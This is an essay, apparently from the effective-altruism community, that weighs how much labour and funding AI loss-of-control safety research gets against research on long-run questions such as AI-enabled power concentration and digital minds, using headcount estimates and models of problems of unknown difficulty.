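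Pachocki made a more specific proposal in November. Companies would slow down according to a shared measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and would agree not to go beyond a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* reported that he had named no first threshold and that no binding agreement existed. Some reasoning techniques also make a model more capable without changing its score, so companies could stay within the limit while their systems continued to improve.

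On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The principles included government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks but continued smaller research projects, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

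New models still kept appearing. In *AI #197*, from early December, the blogger thezvi described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

The political outlook may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democratic leaders wanted AI legislation but might meet resistance from the White House. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The bill is much closer to what Dickens wants than anything the companies have proposed.

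A slowdown of weeks or months now looks achievable, but it would do little to solve the problems on Dickens's list. In the example, a six-week halt across the whole industry would raise the chance of solving all five problems from 0.243% to about 0.255%. The companies also have other uses for the time. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The tests Amodei wants the law to require would focus on biological and cyber threats, loss of control and national security. A company could pass all of them and resume development before anyone had worked out how citizens would keep their influence once governments no longer needed their labour.

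## How many people and how much money go to each

The usual headcounts of AI safety don't separate people who study how citizens could keep their influence from people who work on keeping AI under control. In the most detailed count, Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

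Far fewer people work on long-run civilisational questions than on loss of control. The number is probably around 40, though estimates from about 15 to over 70 are defensible. Most of the 500 work on policy, regulation and advocacy, and much of what they do is meant to keep AI under control.

### How McAleese made his count

McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find through web searches and an AI research tool. He then estimated how many people at each worked on safety, using team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. He described the final figures as intuitive guesses.

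His technical list has 70 entries, a few of which had closed by 2025. About 120 full-time equivalents work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, 100 on evaluation and 80 on the safety of language models in particular. Roughly 200 more are in a miscellaneous category, which is mostly experimental work on subjects such as resistance to attack and human oversight of AI. Fewer than ten work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals and agency.

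The non-technical list originally had 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. McAleese later added four more organisations, bringing the total to 500 FTEs. The original 45 divide as follows.

| Category | FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 223 | European AI Office (50), Centre for the Governance of AI (40) |
| Research | 161 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25), Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20) |
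| Advocacy | 79 | Pause AI (20), The Future Society (18) |
| Forecasting | 20 | Epoch AI (20) |
| Whistleblower support and monitoring of companies | 6 | AI Whistleblower Initiative (5) |

An official at the European AI Office who checks whether a company has tested its models properly is doing work much closer to loss of control than to research on future institutions. Even the research category is broader than it looks. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically relevant to governing transformative AI.

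### People missing from the count

McAleese probably undercounted the technical field. He gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 FTEs, but someone who works there put the number at 18. He listed 30 people on Google DeepMind's safety team, while another reader thought it had more than 40. His list also omitted several Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

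One reader noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were well above his old ones. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people who have been in the field for years, the current total could be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese agreed that adding organisations had raised many of his estimates, but he had also changed his method and now assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff. That assumption inflates the figures for early years and makes growth look slower than it was. The 21% annual growth rate he fitted for technical FTEs is therefore less informative than the doubling between his 2022 and 2025 totals, though the doubling also partly reflects a more thorough search.

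A newer dataset counts papers instead of people. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

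Most of this growth came from outside the organisations that a list like McAleese's would include. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable texts had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of the nine safety papers in 2019. This supports the view that McAleese's total is too low, but it doesn't show by how much, because many of the researchers without such a link may write one safety paper among several on other subjects.

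The dataset contains 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on training models to be aligned, but only 26 on policy and governance, eight on strategy and forecasting, and two on AI welfare. Economists and political theorists rarely publish at these conferences, so the counts are a poor measure of how much institutional research exists. They do suggest that few of the many machine-learning researchers who have moved into safety work on the long-run questions.

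80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* also says McAleese's total may be an undercount, because it covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major risks from AI, not all of them on power-seeking systems. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the same estimate and notes that one environmental organisation, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. Neither article derives the figure, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

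80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of around 1,000 people for alignment and control. This figure is easier to trace because it is based on McAleese's total of 1,100. Nearly half of that total is non-technical, so his data support a figure closer to 600. The true number may still be near 1,000 if he missed several hundred academics.

### An estimate for the long-run questions

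A count of people working on long-run questions could start with three organisations on McAleese's lists. He gives Forethought 8 FTEs, ACS Research 5 and Formation Research, which studies lock-in, 2. ACS is the group of Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. McAleese lists both ACS and Formation Research as technical, so a few of his 600 technical researchers already work on long-run questions.

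People outside the three organisations also work on parts of the subject. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who were trying to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who did so full time. 80,000 Hours says that only a handful of people work on how society should treat digital minds. Turning these descriptions into numbers takes some guesswork. The middle estimate below assumes that, outside the three organisations, 36 people spend half their time on power concentration and five work full time on digital minds. The low estimate assumes that the three organisations already employ all of these people. The high estimate assumes that 48 people work on power concentration and ten on digital minds, all full time and outside the three organisations.

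| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, ACS Research and Formation Research | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Power concentration, elsewhere | 0 | 18 | 48 |
| Digital minds, elsewhere | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total FTEs | 15 | 38 | 73 |

The ratio of the 600 technical researchers to the middle estimate is about 16 to 1. It is 40 to 1 for the low estimate and 8 to 1 for the high estimate.

These numbers could be wrong in either direction. Forethought was recruiting in 2025 and may have grown since McAleese counted its staff. But some of its research, such as the proposal to train risk-averse AI systems, is loss-of-control work. The estimate also leaves out people at other organisations who study space governance or the distribution of wealth from AI, because nobody on either list works mainly on those subjects.

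A sixteenfold difference is within the range that 80,000 Hours treats as close to a toss-up. Headcount would therefore not be enough to decide where the next researcher should go, even if it reliably indicated value when nobody knows how hard the problems are.

### Funding

Estimates of money are rougher than estimates of people. 80,000 Hours puts spending on alignment and control at about $1 billion a year, counting only grants and government funding. It intends this as an upper estimate, accurate to an order of magnitude, and says the true amount could be much lower. By comparison, companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in making AI more powerful.

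A rough calculation supports the suspicion that $1 billion is too high. Assuming each of McAleese's 1,100 people costs $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, together they cost $330 million. Computing power for experiments would add to that, but it would have to cost about twice as much as the people to bring the total to $1 billion.

Control research has several kinds of funder. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, mention OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman AI and the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with backing from governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropists. They also report $336 million in AI safety funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That figure comes from a survey of funding in 2023, so it omits the years in which the field grew fastest and doesn't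 show the current annual budget.

The conference papers show how much academic safety research has relied on this one philanthropic funder. Researchers thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, and the next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, in ten and eight. A change of priorities at Coefficient Giving could therefore alter the balance between the two kinds of work more than the career decisions of many individual researchers could.

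Hadshar knew of only one public round of grants for work on AI-enabled power concentration by September 2025, a $4 million programme, although more money was available privately. At $300,000 each, the 38 people in the middle estimate would cost about $11 million a year. If that is roughly right, sources other than the public programme already pay for most work on long-run questions, and the ratio of spending is probably in the tens. Dividing $1 billion by $4 million gives 250 to 1, which greatly exaggerates the gap because it compares an upper estimate for a whole field with a single programme in another.

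Müller and Spielkamp work at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies how automated systems affect society. They argue that funders give too much to research on hypothetical superintelligence and too little to institutional dangers that already exist. In the scenario they describe, human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to coordinate, and governments then cannot deal with threats to humanity's survival. They consider this about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, but concede that showing such a bias would require more empirical research. Someone could therefore think institutions are badly underfunded without sharing MacAskill's views about the distant future.

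### MacAskill's ratio and the summit survey

In his May 2026 comments on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill estimated that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work on AI-enabled extreme concentration of human power. The estimate covered only resources from the effective altruism and AI safety communities, and he put a question mark after it. He thought longtermists' recent move towards working on concentration of power was partly a correction of this imbalance.

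The headcounts are consistent with his range. If the few dozen people Hadshar mentions amount to 18 FTEs, there are about 33 technical safety researchers per FTE. Including everyone on McAleese's non-technical list raises the ratio to about 61, although some of those people also work on concentrated power. The ratio would fall below ten only with an unusually generous count of the smaller field, such as 73 FTEs, a total that includes digital minds and lock-in.

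Adjusting for quality could change the ratio considerably. A year of work by someone who has thought about coups for a decade may be worth several years of work by newcomers. If the people working on concentrated power were on average three times as productive as safety researchers, a ratio of 33 in headcount would become 11 in quality-adjusted labour. MacAskill did not explain how he made the adjustment. His range is wide enough to allow for much disagreement about it, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he belongs to the same community as many of the people he is assessing.

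He also reported a survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked participants to imagine allocating a highly capable person who could work productively on any problem, and to rank nine areas by priority. Combining their answers produced this order:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Risks from misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after artificial general intelligence
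5. Biological risks
6. AI character
7. AI wellbeing and rights
8. Acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other
9. Space governance

Only 16 people answered. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and thought the people who chose to respond were probably unrepresentative. One or two people could have changed the order of neighbouring areas, so it would be unwise to conclude much from concentrated power ranking just ahead of misaligned AI.

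The question was also only about where one more capable person should go, so a respondent could put concentrated power first and still consider misaligned AI the greater danger. The survey therefore fits MacAskill's claim that some longtermists have changed their priorities, but it does not show that they have moved many people or much money. Respondents ranked space governance low, so they evidently thought some long-run questions deserved an extra person much more than others, which is a reason not to treat those questions as one neglected field.

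### Where to draw the boundary

All these ratios depend on who counts as working on each problem. Suppose 10,000 economists, political scientists and constitutional lawyers study concentrated power in general (the number is invented). If 1% of their work helps with the long-run questions about AI, they add 100 FTEs to the 38 in the middle estimate. If 5% helps, they add 500, and the two fields become almost equal in size.

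How much existing scholarship helps depends on the problem. A constitutional lawyer's findings about why courts failed to stop a coup may apply equally to a coup carried out with AI. But if she finds that the coup collapsed because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, that may be of little use once a government has replaced its soldiers with obedient machines. This scholarship mostly describes societies whose rulers needed their people, so it probably helps least with the questions researchers at Forethought and ACS consider most important.

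AlgorithmWatch is a borderline case. It develops methods for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and investigates how chatbots handle elections. McAleese included two comparable organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each, but not AlgorithmWatch. He could reasonably have included all three or none. Their work belongs with the long-run questions if protecting rights now makes institutions more likely to survive much more capable AI, as Müller and Spielkamp believe it does.

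What counts as loss-of-control work is just as uncertain, mainly because of AI companies. McAleese counted 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Readers were surprised by how small the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were, and he acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. If UA.News is right, the staff Anthropic moved to safety and monitoring in late 2026 alone outnumber the 90 he counted at all four companies.

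Many more employees work for commercial reasons on making models more obedient or harder to misuse. The table shows how the ratio changes if we count 1,000 of them as safety researchers, a number that is also invented.

| Who counts | Loss of control | Long-run questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical total and the middle estimate | 600 | 38 | 16 |
| The same, without the four AI companies | 510 | 38 | 13 |
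| The same, with 1,000 more company employees | 1,600 | 38 | 42 |
| The same, with 1% of the work of 10,000 scholars | 600 | 138 | 4 |
| The same, with 5% of the work of 10,000 scholars | 600 | 538 | 1.1 |

Whether commercial work should count depends on what the ratio is for. If you want to know how much good one more researcher would do, a company's motives don't matter, because once its engineers have found a way to make models more obedient, nobody else needs to find it. Their work counts for less if the company keeps the method secret, or if they stop once the product is good enough to sell. But if you want to know whether donors have divided their money well, commercial work doesn't belong in the ratio, because donors did not choose to fund it.

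MacAskill limited his ratio to two communities, so it applies to the question about donors. He could be right that those communities spend 10 to 100 times as much on AI safety as on long-run civilisational questions, even if society as a whole divides its effort quite differently. This imbalance would justify moving some of their money only if scholars and officials elsewhere are not already doing the work it would fund.

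The researcher with two job offers can make a narrower comparison. To count the people working on tests of deceptive behaviour, she could start with the roughly 100 FTEs McAleese lists under evaluation and add the company employees who run similar tests. For those studying political institutions in an economy without human labour, she could start with the 13 at Forethought and ACS, subtract those who work on other questions, and add any political scientists whose conclusions would still hold if governments no longer needed workers or soldiers.

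## Whether scarce effort predicts high value when difficulty is unknown

The researcher can't tell how much good she would do in each field just by counting the people already there. She also needs to know how the chance of success grows with effort. Anyone could estimate fairly well what it would take to give every child a laptop, but designing institutions that protect people whose labour nobody needs might take a hundred more person-years or a hundred thousand.

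In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project proposed a way to reason about such problems. In his model, an additional person is more valuable when few people work on the problem. But this advantage can shrink or vanish if people need the answer by a certain date and expect the small field to grow.

### A model of unknown difficulty

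Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D. People achieve nothing until they have spent D units of effort, and then they have solved the whole problem. Nobody knows D in advance. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that you would give D no more than a 30% chance of falling in any tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 person-years.

Someone that ignorant has little reason to think D is likelier to lie between 100 and 200 than between 1,000 and 2,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of D, which gives every doubling of effort the same probability. If x is the least effort that might be enough and y is the most, the chance of success before people have spent z is

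ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Now suppose people have spent z without success. D must be larger than z, so all the remaining belief lies between z and y, and the chance of success by some later total w is ln(w/z)/ln(y/z). Since ln w rises at a rate of 1/w, the chance that the next unit after z succeeds is

1 / (z ln(y/z))

This formula, which appears in Cotton-Barratt's post, assumes that people are certain to succeed by y. If their chance of success by then is only p, the chance for the next unit becomes

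p / (z ln(y/z))

Cotton-Barratt uses the same adjustment in his follow-up post on cost-effectiveness, where he also points out that the formula closely resembles the three-factor framework, although he did not set out to reproduce it. Neglectedness is 1/z, tractability is p/ln(y/z), and multiplying by the benefit of a solution accounts for importance.

The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in y, which Cotton-Barratt thinks can rarely change the answer by more than about a factor of ten. An error in p changes the answer proportionally. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked about problems that might be impossible, and Cotton-Barratt answered that one should multiply by the chance that a solution exists.

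The model also assumes that people would recognise a solution if they had one. That is reasonable for a mathematical proof, but people who study long-run civilisational questions often can't tell how much progress they have made. So sixty person-years without an agreed answer may be only weak evidence that finding one takes more than sixty.

Researchers usually solve a problem eventually, so an extra person mostly brings the solution forward. Suppose a solution would bring a benefit B each year, and people currently spend R a year on the problem. An extra unit of effort brings forward a solution found in a given year by one divided by that year's spending. If spending grows steadily and other people don't react to the extra unit, Cotton-Barratt's estimate of its value is approximately

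pB / (R ln(y/z))

His example is nuclear fusion. If spending is $5 billion a year, success would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level, each extra dollar is worth about $22.

### Two fields compared

The following numbers are illustrative. People have spent 3,000 person-years on a technical field that tries to keep AI under control, and have a 60% chance of solving its problem by the time the total reaches 30,000 person-years. They have spent 60 person-years on a civilisational field, and have a 10% chance of solving its problem by the time the total reaches 60,000. Solving either problem would do the same amount of good.

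The next person-year has a chance of 0.6/(3,000 × ln 10), or about 0.000087, of solving the technical problem. Its chance of solving the civilisational problem is 0.1/(60 × ln 1,000), or about 0.00024. The chance is nearly three times as high in the harder field, and it stays higher until that field's p falls below about 0.036.

If the civilisational problem might take 600,000 person-years, with the same 10% chance of success by then, its figure falls only from 0.00024 to 0.00018. But somebody who shares Dickens's view of how little progress philosophers have made in 300 years might put p at 1%, which makes the figure less than a third of the technical one. Nobody has a good way to estimate p for a question such as how to share power with digital minds, so people who agree about headcounts can still disagree about where to work.

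Cotton-Barratt's cost-effectiveness formula uses yearly effort instead of the total so far, which changes the comparison. With about 600 technical researchers and 38 people on the long-run questions, an extra person-year is worth about 0.00043 of a year's benefit in the technical field and 0.00038 in the civilisational one. The smaller field no longer comes out ahead because 38 people a year is a lot compared with the 60 person-years it has had so far. If it keeps growing at that rate, over 60% a year, other people will soon do whatever the extra person would have done. Few fields grow that fast for long, so the near-tie is only suggestive.

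### What a deadline changes

How much sooner a solution arrives is the wrong measure if people need it by a particular time. For example, a plan for keeping soldiers loyal to the constitution is not much use once a government has replaced them with machines. Fin Moorhouse's *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) gives a version of the model that fits such cases.

Let W be the total effort that people will have spent by the deadline without the extra person. An extra unit now matters only if the difficulty lies just above W, so that everyone else would narrowly have failed. The chance that others solve the problem in time is p ln(W/z)/ln(y/z), and one more unit raises it by

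p / (W ln(y/z))

This formula is the same as the earlier one, except that W replaces the z outside the logarithm. Suppose the technical field will reach 10,000 person-years by the deadline and the civilisational field 1,000.

| | Technical field | Civilisational field |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years so far (z) | 3,000 | 60 |
| Upper limit (y) | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Chance of success by the upper limit (p) | 60% | 10% |
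| Chance that the next person-year succeeds | 0.000087 | 0.00024 |
| Person-years expected by the deadline (W) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success by the deadline | 31% | 4% |
| Increase in that chance from one more person-year | 0.000026 | 0.000014 |

The order has reversed because the technical figure falls by a factor of about 3 and the civilisational one by almost 17, the same factors by which the fields grow before the deadline. Expected total effort therefore matters more than current headcount. An extra person may add less to a tiny field that many people are about to join than to a larger one that has stopped growing.

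The reversal depends on that growth. If each field kept its present headcount for ten years, the totals would be about 9,000 and 440 person-years. One more person-year would then add 0.000029 in the technical field and 0.000033 in the civilisational one, so the smaller field would again be slightly ahead. An earlier deadline also lowers both totals, which is one reason some people concentrate on dangers that could arrive soon.

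Uncertainty about growth also raises the figure for the small field. If the civilisational field has an even chance of reaching 500 or 1,500 person-years, its figure is 0.000019, compared with 0.000014 if it is certain to reach 1,000, because an extra person is worth much more when few others join.

The technical numbers also fail Cotton-Barratt's own test, because 60% of the probability falls in a single tenfold range, twice what he allows for a problem of unknown difficulty. If the 60% instead covers everything up to 300,000 person-years, the technical figure with a deadline halves to 0.000013, slightly below the civilisational one. The technical field's advantage therefore comes partly from confidence that people can solve the control problem with at most ten times the effort they have already made. Somebody who thinks control might be extraordinarily hard should not be that confident.

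The calculation counts each person-year of work as adding one person-year to the total. finm notes that it should count the change in everyone's effort. A researcher who persuades four colleagues to join her adds about five person-years for each one she works, while a researcher who takes a grant that would otherwise have funded someone equally good may add none.

### Fields made up of many problems

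Both kinds of AI safety research cover many problems. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that a field of many different problems also has roughly logarithmic returns. This claim is about the returns a field actually achieves, whereas the claim about a single problem is about the returns people should expect before they know how hard it is.

In his explanation, problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and about as many need 10 to 100 units of effort as need 100 to 1,000. The hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If people solve the easiest first, each tenfold range of difficulty takes about ten times as much effort as the previous one and yields about the same benefit. Each doubling of total effort therefore adds about the same amount of good.

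Returns can be roughly logarithmic even if people don't know the difficulties in advance. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar curve when they choose the problems with the most benefit for the effort required. If they know nothing and work on every problem at once, returns fall a little more slowly. In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total effort doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of extra effort would halve under logarithmic returns, but it falls by a factor of about 1.4 if people work on everything at once. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

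The explanation fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. It is also unreliable near the beginning and end of a field, and research on long-run questions is near its beginning.

Cotton-Barratt offers several pieces of evidence for logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that the rate of first-rate scientific discoveries stayed steady while the resources for science grew exponentially, as it would if returns were logarithmic. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has likewise risen about linearly while spending has grown exponentially. The cost of making a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption.

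These patterns fit the law, but some of them could have other causes. Cotton-Barratt concedes that drug approvals may have slowed partly for reasons other than researchers finding the easy drugs first. The most relevant evidence is a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. He found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones. However, the number of first-rate contributors is an uncertain measure of progress.

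How much a headcount can show depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. With 600 people in one field and 38 in the other, logarithmic returns make an extra person worth about 16 times as much in the small field, if everything else is equal. With square-root returns, the factor would be about 4. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Coefficient Giving treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default and cites Cotton-Barratt's model. In 2021, however, Coefficient Giving used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for the charity evaluator GiveWell. On that curve, an extra person would be worth less than three times as much in the small field.

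### Problems that pay only when fully solved

Some problems yield hardly any benefit until they are completely solved. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the examples of eliminating an infectious disease and building friendly AI, if any flaw in the AI would still be catastrophic. If such a problem takes a fixed number of hours to solve, each hour is equally necessary and the first researchers contribute no more than the last, so diminishing returns are largely irrelevant.

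The objection is correct when people know how many hours the problem will take. It is weaker when they don't, because Cotton-Barratt's model already assumes that partial solutions are worthless. The model's logarithmic returns come entirely from uncertainty about how much work a solution requires. Even so, one additional person's work will almost certainly not decide the result.

finm worries that people forget this. Suppose others will spend 1,000 person-years on a problem, a community can add 100, and its best guess is that the problem needs 1,050. The community may conclude that everything depends on it. If the difficulty could really lie anywhere from 60 to 60,000 on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the extra 100 makes the difference is ln(1.1)/ln(1,000), or 1.4%, and that assumes a solution exists.

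Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that a single best guess can also mislead in the other direction. The middle of this range on a logarithmic scale is about 1,900 person-years. A community that took this as its estimate would give up, since 1,100 falls well short, but it would still have a 1.4% chance of making the difference. finm recommends a "moderate fatalism", in which you think you are unlikely to make the difference but that the chance still justifies the work.

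A related mistake is to estimate importance and tractability separately and then multiply the averages. In finm's example, somebody tosses a coin to decide which of two puzzles to put in a box. One pays $1,000 but has at most a 0.1% chance of being solved, while the other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about one half, so multiplying them gives an expected value of about $250. The actual expected value is about $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that is nearly impossible.

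Long-run civilisational questions could resemble the box. Working out which minds are conscious might be enormously important but nearly impossible, while drafting procurement rules that make a coup harder is feasible but would achieve less. Giving the whole field one score for importance and another for tractability would then overstate its value. It is safer to estimate the value of each project and add up the estimates.

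Partial solutions to many institutional problems are also useful. For example, a law against secret loyalties in AI systems could prevent a coup even if nobody ever works out how to distribute power in general.

### Fixed costs and increasing returns

Donny Feng argues that returns often rise before they fall. Some projects, such as new infrastructure or legislation, need a large investment before they produce anything. Others become more useful as more people adopt them, and people also get better at the work with practice. Diminishing returns are most likely where benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bed nets against malaria, because one family's net is useful whether or not other families have one.

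One of Feng's examples is solar power, which is not neglected. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Yet solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and further investment lowers costs and encourages people to build the storage and grid connections that make solar more useful. Someone who moved money from solar to geothermal only because geothermal was less crowded could lose those gains.

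This affects a field of 38 people more than a field of 600. Suppose the civilisational problem needs at least 500 person-years, because researchers must first agree on concepts, collect data and train one another. The lowest possible difficulty in the model then rises from 60 person-years to 500. If the field reaches 1,000 person-years by the deadline, one more person-year adds 0.000021 to the chance of success, up from 0.000014. If the field reaches only 440, one more adds nothing, because the total is still below the minimum.

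With the fixed cost, an extra person may be worth something only if many others join, whereas without it she was worth more if few did. Before treating the field's small size as a reason to join, she would do well to ask funders whether they intend to support it for a decade. A funder able to pay for the missing 60 person-years could get the field past the threshold, which a single researcher could not do.

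Economists often assume diminishing returns for firms because a firm with increasing returns can undercut its competitors and grow until its returns stop increasing. Charities and research fields have no such mechanism. Donors may not notice that a field would be more productive if it were larger, so a promising field can remain too small for years.

### When failure may mean a bad approach

In Cotton-Barratt's model, each unit of unsuccessful effort is evidence that the problem is harder. But people may also fail because they tried the wrong approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) mathematically models someone who can't tell which of these explains their failure.

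The solver pays a cost to think of each new approach. An approach is either valid or flawed, and a flawed one never works. On a valid approach, success comes at random at a rate λ, which is higher if the problem is easy than if it is hard. If the solver knows λ and started with a belief v₀ that an approach was valid, her belief after spending effort K on it without success is

v(K) = v₀e^(−λK) / (v₀e^(−λK) + 1 − v₀)

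The belief falls as K grows. When it has fallen far enough, she should think of a new approach and never return to the old one.

A solver who doesn't know whether a problem is easy or hard should go back to old approaches. In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard, in which case success on a valid approach comes half as fast. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06, then tries a second for equally long. By the time she switches, her belief that the first approach is valid has dropped from 75% to about 41%. When the second approach fails too, she thinks the problem is more likely to be hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach, and her belief in that approach rises to about 43%. She then divides her time between the two for a while before looking for a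 third.

Work on a flawed approach gives no information about the problem's difficulty, because that approach would have failed however easy the problem was. Someone who keeps failing with the same few approaches eventually becomes almost certain that they are all flawed, and her belief about the difficulty returns to where it started. In Wu's model, she always tries something new eventually, as long as hard problems can be solved. If hard problems are impossible, only a limited number of approaches are worth trying.

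Total person-years can therefore be a poor measure of difficulty. If most of the technical field's 3,000 person-years went into methods that could never control a superintelligent system, they are much weaker evidence of difficulty than the total suggests. Likewise, sixty person-years spent on a single theory of institutions would be weak evidence of how hard the subject is, and the same effort spread across ten sensible theories would be stronger evidence.

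Wu also considers an investor who pays for an entrepreneur's work in return for part of the proceeds. Both want success as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur has to think of new approaches herself and receives only some of the benefit. She therefore stays with each approach too long and tries too few. Researchers on grants may have a similar incentive, since they lose time and reputation when they try a new approach, while most of the benefit goes to other people. In some cases the investor does best with terms that tolerate or even reward early failure. Funders of research without settled methods could try similar terms.

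Wu's theory covers one solver whose approaches look equally good at first, and Wu does not test it on data about real research fields.

### Neglected approaches inside crowded problems

A problem can receive a lot of effort while people ignore one of the best ways to solve it. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes measuring effort for each solution separately. Its example is nuclear war, which funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year trying to prevent. Only a small part of philanthropic and other spending goes to limiting the damage if one happens, for instance by finding foods that people could produce without sunlight.

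A researcher can also find a neglected subject within technical work on loss of control. Fewer than ten people work on agent foundations, so by headcount alone it is more neglected than all research on long-run questions combined.

The warning from 80,000 Hours about narrowly defined problems also applies here. A commenter who was applying for a job in biotechnology described a company that used an unusual kind of molecule to detect substances. It had almost no competitors using such molecules but a huge number selling tests. If customers care only about whether a test works, the relevant competitors are all the firms that sell tests.

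The same question applies to approaches in AI safety. If several methods could each keep a model under control, success with a popular one removes the need for the neglected one, so the total effort on all of them is relevant. If developers need every method, as with layers of security, progress on the popular ones makes the neglected one more valuable. An approach may also have few people working on it because others examined it and gave up.

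Another commenter thought that specific solutions were too narrow for planning a career, because the best ones change. A researcher might reasonably plan to work on institutions for twenty years, but it would be unwise to commit for that long to one proposal for a space treaty.

### Personal fit

The models treat all person-years as equal. *Against neglectedness* objects that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, and that someone exceptional in one field may be ordinary in another. It therefore recommends comparing pairs of a person and a cause, instead of comparing causes first and considering the person afterwards.

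80,000 Hours allows for a hundredfold range in personal fit, and even a small part of that range could decide the comparison here. With the deadline, the technical field was ahead by a factor of 1.8, so the researcher would do more good in the civilisational field if she were twice as productive there. Without the deadline, the civilisational field was ahead by a factor of 2.8, so being three times as good at building tests would reverse the result. Her productivity could easily differ that much between machine learning and political theory. She could also easily misjudge the difference, particularly in a field where nobody can tell her whether her work is any good. She would probably learn more from trying a project in each field than from a more accurate count of the researchers in them.

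How much a researcher can add to a field depends on what the field lacks as well as what she is good at. Feng points out that a well-funded field may be short of people with a particular skill, since money can move quickly but training takes years. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. On that formula, if a field's funding quadruples while the number of people stays the same, one more person adds twice as much as before. If money and people were simply added up, the same field would look more crowded and so less worth joining.

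### Whether to drop the factor

Some critics would drop neglectedness and ask only how important a problem is and how much one more person could achieve now. They complain that people dismiss good projects because the general area isn't neglected, without checking whether the existing work is any good. *Against neglectedness* describes repeated conversations in which people dismissed climate change this way. It also calls it odd to treat money flowing into an area as a reason to avoid it, since few entrepreneurs would.

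The framework also gives no usable answer when nobody works on a problem, because the first person increases effort by an infinite percentage. Cotton-Barratt's model avoids this by starting at x, the least effort that could be enough to solve the problem, but somebody still has to estimate x.

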